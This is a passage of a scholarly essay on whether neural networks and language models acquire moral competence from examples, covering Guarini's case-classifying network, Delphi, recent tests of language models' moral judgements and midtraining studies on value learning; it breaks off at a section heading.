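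Some generalists argue that wise people must grasp more than this. They say a wise person can reliably judge a wide range of unfamiliar situations, which would be impossible unless there were a limited number of morally relevant features that affected one another in regular ways. Critics reply that this argument exaggerates what wise people can do. A person may have excellent judgement in the situations people usually face and still be at a loss in a completely new one, like a network whose training examples left something out.

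### Training a network on killing and letting die

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building networks that classify short moral cases. He explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics rather than to build machines that behave well.

His Moral Case Classifier has eight input units, 24 middle or "hidden" units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence", and then a consequence. Each phrase is a pattern across the eight input units. To judge the whole case, the network has to retain information about the earlier phrases. After each phrase, another 24 units copy the activity of the hidden units and feed it back to them along with the next phrase. This design is called a simple recurrent network.

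All the cases involve Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions draw on six motives, such as revenge or making money, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network should output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

Guarini compared two training methods. In the first, the target output stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In the second, called subcase training, the network must also classify the case before it is complete. Subcase training was always faster, and it succeeded with some networks that the first method couldn't train. The result is relevant to comparisons between networks and children, because a child may also condemn a blow and then change her mind when she hears more. But Guarini's trainer supplied the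 right answer at each stage, which few parents do.

Guarini gives no overall accuracy for the 267 test cases and no list of the network's mistakes, so it is hard to judge how well it generalised. He does report detailed results for one group of cases, which come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and argues from this that a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases someone has forced one person to keep another alive.

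Guarini's labels treated the two situations differently. Allowing someone to die to free oneself from an imposed burden, as with the violinist, was permissible, whereas killing someone for the same reason was not. The training set contained four cases of each kind:

| Way of gaining freedom from an imposed burden | Training cases | Test cases | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing someone to die | 4 | 33 | permissible in every case |
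| Killing someone | 4 | 33 | impermissible in every case |

After training on eight labelled cases, the network labelled all 66 new ones correctly. However, it could have done this using only whether Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die, since that difference separates all the permissible cases in the table from all the impermissible ones. The test cases were also new combinations of phrases rather than new kinds of situation.

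### Do the features count separately?

The network's outputs alone don't show how it combines killing and freedom from a burden. Guarini wanted to know whether killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, with killing outweighing freedom, or whether the combination counts as an indivisible whole, as a thorough holist might say.

Guarini first tested the features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although it had received no direct training on that as a complete case. He then replaced the verb with a blank, a pattern the network had never received, so that the case said only that Jill did something to Jack and that freedom from an imposed burden resulted. The network classified this as permissible. So killing seems to count against an act, and freedom from an imposed burden seems to count in its favour.

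Both tests have possible confounds. Subcase training gives a network targets for incomplete cases, so it may already have learned what to output after "Jill kills Jack" in the middle of a longer description. A pattern that is new to a network may also resemble one it has learned. If the blank resembled the pattern for "allows to die", the network might have classified the case as permissible for that reason.

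Guarini next looked at the activity of the hidden units, which represents each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which points vary most. The main direction separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end, and cases with more of these features generally moved further. Self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from a burden moved a case towards the permissible end.

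Similar features also added up along another direction. Permissible cases scored high on it if they involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocent people, and higher still if they involved both. Guarini argues that there would be no reason to expect such order if every combination of features counted as an indivisible whole.

The trainer had given the network only verdicts and hadn't labelled which cases were alike. Guarini notes that adults don't explain to children in great detail which acts are alike either, yet children recognise the similarities. His network shows that a learner can acquire a sense of similarity as a by-product of learning verdicts, so children's sense of similarity need not be innate.

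He was surprised that a case of killing to escape a burden, which the network classified as impermissible, lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. He measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of points is scattered. For example, a point might be 5 units from the centre of one group and 3 from the centre of another. If points in the first group typically lie 4 units from their centre and points in the second only 1 unit, the relative distances are 5/4 = 1.25 and 3/1 = 3. By this measure the point is closer to the first group, although the centre of the second is nearer.

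Guarini's explanation is that the two features keep their directions throughout the network but change in weight. With invented numbers, freedom might contribute 3 and killing −2 in the hidden units, giving a total of 1 and putting the case on the permissible side. The connections to the output might change these contributions to 2 and −3, giving a total of −1 and the output "impermissible". This is possible, but the case's position in the hidden units could also reflect information that doesn't affect the output. Guarini accepts that another measure of distance could give a different result.

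The mismatch may model how people change their minds. Someone who thinks killing to escape a burden is wrong may feel that it resembles cases she accepts, and conclude that it is permissible too. The network can't do this itself. Guarini (2013) acknowledges in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that it can't represent its reasons or offer them to anyone, but suggests that another system could use the network's similarities to reason about cases.

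### Contributory standards

Guarini concludes that *contributory standards* describe his network better than thorough holism does. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict alone. If "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard, the fact that Jill killed Jack counts against what she did, but the fact that she was defending herself may outweigh it. An exceptionless rule would make the killing wrong whatever the circumstances.

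In the strong version of this idea, a feature always counts by the same amount, like the weights of 2 and −2 in the four-case network. Guarini prefers a weak version, in which the direction is fixed but the amount can vary. For example, on his view killing counts against an act in both a bank robbery and a just war, but planning may change how much. It may make the killing worse when a robber plans to shoot the cashiers even if they don't resist, and less bad in a just war, because careful planning stops the killing from getting out of hand.

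Some circumstances can also cancel a reason. The fact that an act breaks a promise normally counts against it, but perhaps not if keeping the promise has become impossible. A contributory standard can include such conditions if the list is short enough to grasp. For example, "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is a usable standard, but nobody could reason with it if the exceptions went on for 1,000 pages.

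Dancy objects that we cannot find out which way a feature counts by considering it alone. If we consider only that an act breaks a promise, for example, we ignore whether the promise could be kept, and then we can't tell whether breaking it matters. Guarini answers that we should set aside only the other features that count for or against the act, and keep the conditions that determine whether the feature is a reason at all. He admits that this works only if no feature both counts for or against an act and determines whether another feature is a reason. This limits his answer, since someone might think that self-defence both counts in favour of killing an attacker and cancels the usual reason against it.

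Guarini uses an example to argue that killing still counts against an act even when the act is justified. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can get out only by killing him. In a second version they can get out by wounding him badly, and in a third they only have to ask him to make a small effort. The first version seems morally much more like the second than the third. This is easy to explain if killing and wounding both count against the act, even though saving the others outweighs them. If saving the others cancelled the reason against killing, the first version should be no more troubling than the third.

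He also argues that a learner could not generalise if features had no usual direction. If killing counted neither for nor against an act until one knew the whole situation, he thinks, the learner would have to store every verdict separately, as in a lookup table. Dancy recognises this worry and allows features to have a default direction, which the context can reverse.

Guarini's argument goes too far, because a pattern can lie in a combination of features even if none of them counts for or against an outcome by itself. Suppose two children, Ann and Ben, have been equally helpful, and their father gives out sweets. The outcome is unfair if exactly one of them gets a sweet, so knowing that Ann gets one doesn't tell us whether it is fair unless we also know whether Ben does. A network with a hidden layer can learn this pattern, and so can a small child. But the example doesn't help particularists,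 because "give both the same" is a principle. It suggests that moral learning needs a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim, but that the pattern need not consist of features that each usually count for or against an outcome.

Guarini describes a position between the two camps. Perhaps nobody could master morality unless some features strongly tended to count one way, but nobody could list all the exceptions in words. Learning would then depend on something general, as generalists think, but people couldn't write it down, as particularists think. He doesn't claim that this is true of people or even of his network, whose cases are too simple.

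### What the inputs leave out

The order in the network's activation space may come from the labels. Someone who thinks that killing counts against an act and self-defence in its favour will tend to label cases accordingly, and a network that learns those labels well is likely to reflect the same weighing. The experiment shows that a network can acquire contributory standards without anyone stating them, but it is weaker evidence that morality or the human brain has this structure. It would be useful to train the same network on labels in which a feature often counts for an act in one case and against it in another, and see whether the network generalised less well and whether its activation space still looked orderly.

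If each of the 24 copying units feeds every hidden unit, as is usual in such networks, the network also has about 800 weights but only 59 training cases. Many different settings of the weights would probably fit those cases, and some might produce a less orderly activation space. Guarini says that nothing in his work suggests that a network of 57 units is biologically plausible.

The network's greatest limitation, which the four-case unit shares, is that its inputs already include much of the moral judgement. Phrases such as "in self-defence" and "many innocents suffer" settle questions that people often disagree about. For particularists, noticing which features matter is a large part of moral competence. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Jackson describes their view of moral reasoning as attunement to the salient features of a situation, and says that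 they reject accounts of moral education that emphasise knowing and applying rules.

Guarini illustrates the problem with two crimes, a rape and an enslavement, whose descriptions have no phrase in common. Someone who has learned that both are wrong may see no other similarity between them until she learns the concept of autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. She may then suddenly see that both violate autonomy. His network could change in this way only if someone rewrote its cases to mention autonomy and trained it further, and he doubts that this resembles what happens in people. He suggests that a separate system could extract such features from a description and pass them to the network. That system would have to recognise a violation of autonomy in a story that never uses the word.

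## Whether trained networks extend moral norms to new cases as people do

Guarini had to describe each case to his network in ready-made phrases such as "in self-defence". Language models take ordinary sentences as input, so researchers can give them the same stories they give to people. They can therefore test step 5 of the argument, the claim that neural networks can acquire moral competence and extend norms to new cases as people do.

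Suppose a model correctly answers that it is wrong for a girl to read her brother's diary without asking. Researchers can change the story in four ways:

| Test | Changed story | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Without his permission, a girl looks through the diary her brother keeps | Still wrong |
| Irrelevant detail | The diary is green, and it has just started to rain | Still wrong |
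| New case under a known norm | She reads the messages on his phone | Wrong |
| Justified exception | He has gone missing, and the diary may show where he is | Not wrong |

A model that called every act wrong would pass all these tests except the last. A model that changed its verdict whenever somebody added a sentence would pass the exception test but fail on the green diary. To extend norms as people do, a model has to respond to the same details that people respond to, and no others. People aren't perfect at this either, so a fair test needs to measure them too.

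### Delphi

The best-known attempt to teach a network morality from examples is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user types in a situation, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi outputs a short verdict, such as "it's good". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the first version, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the final one.

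Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, trained on large amounts of text. Researchers then trained it to answer common-sense questions, because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin takes some knowledge of electricity. Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained it on Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and American.

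Norm Bank combines four older datasets. About 21,000 of its judgements come from ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. ETHICS contains clear-cut everyday cases and tasks based on moral theories such as utilitarianism. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the cases to make it harder for a system to answer correctly by relying on telltale words. ETHICS became a standard test of whether language models can predict people's moral judgements.

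Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on Norm Bank judgements kept out of its training. Its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. The comparison favours Delphi, which had learned from over a million judgements from the same sources, while the researchers gave GPT-4 no examples of the answers they wanted. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when they included examples in its prompt.

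Delphi did well even with few judgements, reaching 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples (at most 1,700). Much of this performance must have come from the first two stages of its training. The kind of example mattered too. Delphi learned more from a mixture of simple acts and acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than from a set of simple acts seven times as large. The four-case network likewise needed an example in which consent made a difference.

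However, the test cases came from the same four datasets as the training cases, so this was a rather easy test of generalisation. Delphi did worse when members of the public tried it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi labelled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

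Jiang and colleagues also looked for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers wrote that people *should have* these rights, the figure fell to 0.2%. The change in Delphi's answers is not purely a failure of the rewording test, because the first version can also be read as a claim about what happens in the world, where poor people often lack such rights.

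Another problem is that Norm Bank mixes moral norms with other kinds. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's examples include medical advice, such as not drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and religious rules, such as Mormons not drinking coffee. Jiang and colleagues included a wide range of norms on purpose, because some psychologists doubt that the distinction between moral and conventional norms is coherent. But three-year-olds treat hitting differently from calling a teacher by her first name, even when the teacher allows both. Delphi's accuracy on Norm Bank doesn't show whether it would make the same distinction.

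### Right answers and the reasons for them

A model could also get a case right because the answer was in its training data. Philosophers and journalists have written about the trolley cases many times, and a model trained on their articles can repeat their conclusions. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, that researchers should test for moral competence as well as moral performance, by checking whether a model bases its appropriate answers on morally relevant considerations.

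The distinction matters in practice because the two abilities can lead to different judgments in unfamiliar cases. If a model labels reading the diary as wrong only because it was trained on many similar sentences about diaries, it may not label it wrong when a girl listens to her brother's voice messages. If its judgment depends on whether the material is private, it should label both wrong. Haas and colleagues argue that assessing competence is critical for predicting what a model will do.

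They propose testing models on new cases, including some that resemble a familiar problem but differ from it in an important way. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, says in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that tests should also vary relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

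By 2025, few researchers had tested whether language models extend moral norms to new cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Sixty-six of them used fixed sets of cases, which may have appeared in the training data of later models. Only 28 checked whether a model gave consistent answers to similar cases or repeated questions.

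Despite these concerns, a model that gets a published case right may have judged it well rather than memorised the answer, and its score would be the same either way. The four tests can help to tell these explanations apart, especially when they use unpublished cases.

### New labels for the same options

A 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, cited in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), found that language models could score better than people on ethics datasets and still make basic moral mistakes that people rarely make. Albrecht and colleagues could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

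*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that an even smaller change, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", could alter which option a model chose. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers.

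Labels have no moral meaning, so a model fails when relabelling the options changes its answers. How serious the failure is depends on which answers change. A slight bias towards whichever option is labelled "(A)" would decide a dilemma in which the model otherwise leaned 51% to 49%, but wouldn't lead it to answer that torture is acceptable. A model whose answers to close dilemmas change in this way may still judge clear cases well, although it would be a poor guide to the difficult cases people are most likely to ask about.

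### Whether models rank moral values consistently

Researchers can also test whether a model has stable priorities by changing the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and had them choose the morally worse act in each pair. The two stories in a pair were about people breaking different moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The models were GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

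If a model rates hurting someone as worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend as worse than disobeying a teacher, it should also rate hurting someone as worse than disobeying a teacher. Choices that always follow this pattern are *transitive*. If a model's choices aren't transitive, no ranking from worst to least bad can explain them all.

The researchers used stories at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's choices, meaning the model gave at least half its probability to the higher-ranked option. Only eight sets passed a stricter test that required at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets passing the first test and six passing the second.

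The models clearly weren't choosing at random, because 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. The stories covered seven principles, which makes 21 pairs. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of the 21 pairs, but only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of the seven principles, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would fit a ranking only about once in 416 sets.

But their rankings were unstable. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders of presentation in 30 cases, one for each model at each level of severity. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed whether the choices fit a ranking at all or how they failed to. This measure is strict, since even swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change, but some changes were much bigger. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the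 second least bad in the other.

Averaging the answers made the models look more consistent than they were. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares hurting, betraying and disobeying, and the table gives the probability that it calls the first act in each pair worse:

| Pair | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting or betraying | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
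| Betraying or disobeying | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Hurting or disobeying | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, the model treats hurting as worse than betraying, betraying as worse than disobeying, and disobeying as worse than hurting, so its choices form a cycle. In the reverse order, the cycle runs the other way. Yet the averaged choices give a ranking, with hurting as the worst and disobeying as the least bad. Wasson and colleagues found that the averaged choices of four of the five models fitted a ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people ranked them in an earlier study. For at least three of these four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate sets of choices.

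The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can elaborate. People also reverse their moral choices when the wording or order of the options changes. However, the researchers cite evidence that people's moral choices generally fit rankings, allowing for some variation from one occasion to the next.

### A foul smell before a dilemma

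Irrelevant details can affect people's behaviour too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) mention experiments, whose validity critics have questioned, in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw and colleagues wanted to know whether language models show similar effects.

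The researchers collected 60 distractors, half short texts and half images, to place before moral questions. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out anything as upsetting as a death in the family, because such an event might excuse someone from their usual duties. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025: the small models Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and the larger GPT-4.1.

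Some questions offered a choice between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured

score = probability of following the rule / (probability of following it + probability of breaking it)

Suppose a model gives "help" a probability of 0.72 and "ignore" a probability of 0.08, with the rest going to other words. Its score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. If a story about a foul smell changes the two probabilities to 0.48 and 0.32, the score falls to 0.6.

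The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B. Unpleasant texts lowered its score by more than 30% on average compared with questions that had no distractor, even though the questions had clear answers. Pleasant and neutral texts lowered its score too. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the models' scores by a little over 10% at most. So most of the drop in Llama's score seems to come from adding any text, and only part from the unpleasantness. Llama still failed the test, because getting ready for work has no bearing on whether to help an injured person.

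GPT-4.1 was much steadier. The models judged other people's behaviour in 500 situations from Norm Bank and 250 longer stories from an online forum. The distractors had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts, while Qwen3 4B became over 20% more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant text. The 30% figure is a poor guide to larger models, though we can't tell whether size made the difference because the study included only one large model.

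### Noticing what matters in a new case

In a harder version of the irrelevant-detail test, the model has to pick out the important facts itself. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey used cases with the morally relevant features already highlighted. A test story might contain little more than a promise, a reason for breaking it and the person let down, whereas in real life the promise might be mentioned once in a long conversation about train times.

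Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference, using six models released in 2024 or early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and a group of ordinary people read moral stories, listed the relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and identified what further information would be useful. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing who or what had written them.

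The first experiment used 12 published stories. The second used 12 unpublished ones with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. From the researchers' estimates, we can calculate how often people would prefer each model's list of relevant features to the human one:

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
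| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Four models did better than people on the published stories, but none did on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate the moral reasoning of language models. On the new stories, the models still did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they had listed and reaching a clear conclusion.

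The second set of stories was unpublished and full of irrelevant details, so the models may have done worse on it either because they had no memorized text to draw on or because they failed to pick out what mattered. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding irrelevant details to published stories and removing them from new ones. The human answers were also better than average because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new stories, which suggests either that expertise makes little difference on this task or that the people comparing the answers didn't reward it.

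### When breaking a rule is all right

A model that treats every added detail as irrelevant will miss justified exceptions. Queues are useful for testing this, because almost everyone knows the rule and almost everyone accepts some exceptions. Suppose four people walk straight to the front of the queue in a bakery:

- A man's daughter has just fainted, and he needs water for her.
- A woman has already paid, but the baker gave her the wrong loaf.
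- A man is in a hurry because he got up late.
- A woman's daughter fainted last year, and she wants a bun.

Most people would probably excuse the first two and not the others. A model that never allows exceptions would get two of the four right, as would one that accepts any excuse. A model that has merely learned that fainting is an excuse would get the last case wrong. People can judge excuses they have never heard before because they know roughly what queues are for. The woman with the wrong loaf has already waited her turn, so she isn't taking anyone else's.

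Delphi did well on some tests of this kind. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A rule that excused any act mentioning a child would have got the third case wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations in which added context might change the verdict. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match.

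The model had more trouble when an exception involved breaking the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the model's creators as saying that being in a hurry should never be an acceptable reason for running a red light. Running a red light in an emergency, or stealing to feed one's hungry children, is a more difficult case, according to the article, because people might overlook the offence. When people disagree about a case, it is hard to mark the model's verdict wrong.

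Other mistakes are beyond dispute. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query for which Delphi lacks the reasoning people would use. Creating jobs is normally good, but people see at once that it cannot excuse genocide. The researchers built a second version that breaks a situation into parts, combines Delphi's verdicts on them with ten stated moral principles, such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent overall judgement. If such principles improve the judgements, rules can help a network that learned from examples, even if some other network could do without them.

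### High-minded reasons from small models

Researchers can also ask models to explain their verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models and six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. The models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to DeepSeek's models with 671 billion weights, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

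They classified the explanations using the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and their own interests, so they might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to the law. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles, such as that a life matters more than property. Most adults reason mainly at stage 4.

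Of more than 600 responses, 86% were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people. Larger models scored slightly higher, but every model averaged between 5 and 6, even Ministral 8B (5.17), and the averages barely changed from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that such language normally reflects.

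Small models can evidently produce sophisticated moral language, so such language is weak evidence of moral competence. But the results don't show that the reasoning is fake. A model learns from a great deal of text by educated adults, so there is no obvious reason for it to pass through the stages that children do. The dilemmas are also famous, and other language models assigned the stages, so those models may have assigned higher stages to answers written in a familiar style.

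Some models also gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to stage 3 or 4. The researchers regard this as a logical inconsistency, but in Kohlberg's theory the stage depends on the reasons. Someone can conclude that Heinz should steal the drug because human life is sacred or because his wife would be angry if he didn't, so the choice has no stage of its own. A better test would check whether the stated reason influences the verdict. If a model's stated reason for letting Heinz steal is that his wife will die, its verdict should change in a version of the story where she will recover without the drug.

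### Asking for a checklist instead of an essay

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the sceptics have overstated their case. Lazar also co-authored *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a dataset of moral dilemmas, each with an expert-written checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. Models missed many of these points in their ordinary answers.

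Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair, because an essay doesn't have to mention everything its author considers relevant. They asked the models to write checklists too, and used another language model to measure how much of the human checklists the models' checklists covered. For 100 dilemmas, the checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, covered 89.0% of the human content, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. The checklists by GPT-5.4 covered 88.0%, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%.

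The models' checklists also contained items that the experts had left out. Zhu and Lazar examined 100 dilemmas chosen because many items seemed to appear only in the human checklists. Even in this sample, they counted more than twice as many items that appeared only in the models' checklists. They also found that 44% of the human checklists did not meet MoReBench's own requirement that items be general. Rewriting these checklists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, though some of the increase could be because vaguer items are easier to satisfy.

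These results are good evidence that models know which considerations can matter. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the human content in its checklists, compared with only 54.1% in its ordinary answers. Its checklists also covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Since a much weaker model did as well as a strong one, the checklist task probably doesn't measure everything that makes moral reasoning good. A long enough checklist can cover almost any consideration, but judging a case also requires deciding which few are important. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a checklist shows what a model knows, but that organising this knowledge into a reasonable answer is a different task.

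The sceptical and favourable findings are therefore compatible. Models may treat privacy as important, list good reasons when prompted, and still give a different verdict when the order of the options changes. Older and smaller models produced many of the worst results, and companies have since released stronger models. GPT-4.1 resisted most of the distractors and GPT-5.2 ranked values most consistently, so some of these weaknesses may shrink as models improve, though none of the tests shows that they have disappeared.

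### A fair comparison with children

Children generalise from much less material. A child would have to hear about 466 moral judgements a day for ten years to get through the 1.7 million in Norm Bank. But Delphi did fairly well after at most 1,700, less than one a day for five years, so the number of judgements matters less than what else each learns from. Delphi had already learned from far more text than a child could ever hear, including people's accounts of what is right and wrong. Children see faces, feel pain and find out what happens when they hit somebody, none of which Delphi could do.

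Most of the tests also compare models with adults, often using the adults' written answers. A five-year-old who couldn't write an acceptable list of moral considerations might still notice that a classmate was upset. The experiments with children used puppets, toys and videos, and many measured protests or sharing rather than verdicts. Giving the right answer about taking a toy is different from objecting when a puppet takes one.

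A fairer comparison would teach children and a model the same new norm. Suppose an experimenter invents an animal that is hurt by bright light. The children and a model that can process video watch the same short film, in which someone shines a torch at the animal, it cries out and an adult objects. The experimenter never states a rule, and because the animal is imaginary, neither the children nor the model can have learned the answers beforehand.

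Both then judge four new scenes. The first shows the torch scene from a different angle, the equivalent of rewording. In the second, the person with the torch is wearing a red hat. In the third, somebody opens the curtains and lets in the sun, which should count as wrong even though there is no torch. In the fourth, somebody uses a torch to drive the animal away from a cliff. The experimenter could also ask whether shining the torch would be all right if a teacher allowed it, to test whether they treat the norm as moral.

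The experimenter should repeat the scenes in a different order and count both the children's and the model's inconsistencies. A large model's judgments would still draw on all the text about animals and pain in its training data, while the children's would draw on their own experience of both. Researchers could train several networks on different amounts of text, starting with roughly the amount a child hears, to find out how much a network needs to judge the curtains and the cliff as well as the children did.

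## Teaching networks by demonstration, by rule and by reason

In the film about the torch and the imaginary animal, an adult objects but doesn't say why. She may think it wrong to hurt animals, to waste a battery or to play with somebody else's torch. All three norms fit the film, but only the first rules out opening the curtains. Showing the scene again with other torches and adults wouldn't narrow them down. The experimenter could point viewers to the first norm by adding a film in which somebody borrows a torch to look at a stone and nobody minds, or by telling them that light hurts the animal.

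People who train language models can also demonstrate good conduct, state rules or give reasons, and several research groups have recently compared the results.

### Two values from the same examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because she likes affordable things, because she likes American things, or just because she likes those cheeses.

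Before fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, each copy went through an extra stage of training on artificially generated documents, called midtraining because it comes between general training on text and fine-tuning. The first copy's documents attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the second's to pro-American values. After identical fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

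The reasoning about the four scoldings explains why the documents mattered so much. If both values predict every cheese preference equally well, even a thousand conversations give no evidence for one over the other, so which value the model learns depends on what it has learned beforehand.

Working independently, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with larger models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, but found it easy to undo. They invented a shipping office in which a model decides which crew gets each trading run. Under the office's charter, the run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions price, whereas the rival policy is to save money by hiring the cheapest crew.

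The researchers trained one copy of the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 decisions in which the crew due under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two policies later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

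Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46%.

A careful learner would also have changed its mind, so this is not necessarily a failure to learn from the documents. Suppose the documents put the odds at 9 to 1 that the office wants clerks to follow the charter, and clerks make a mistake in one decision out of 20. When the charter rules out the cheapest crew, a clerk still picks that crew with probability 1/20 if the office wants the charter followed and 19/20 if it wants profit. One such decision shifts the odds to 19 to 9 against the charter, and a second shifts them to about 40 to 1 against. The other 8,028 decisions don't change the odds because they fit both policies.

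On this reading, the documents taught the model what to expect of its trainers, and the trainers then did something else. That is still a practical problem, because a large set of training data is bound to contain some bad examples. It also shows that the model was far from having internalised the charter, since a child who has internalised a norm against stealing doesn't give it up after seeing two thefts.

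### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

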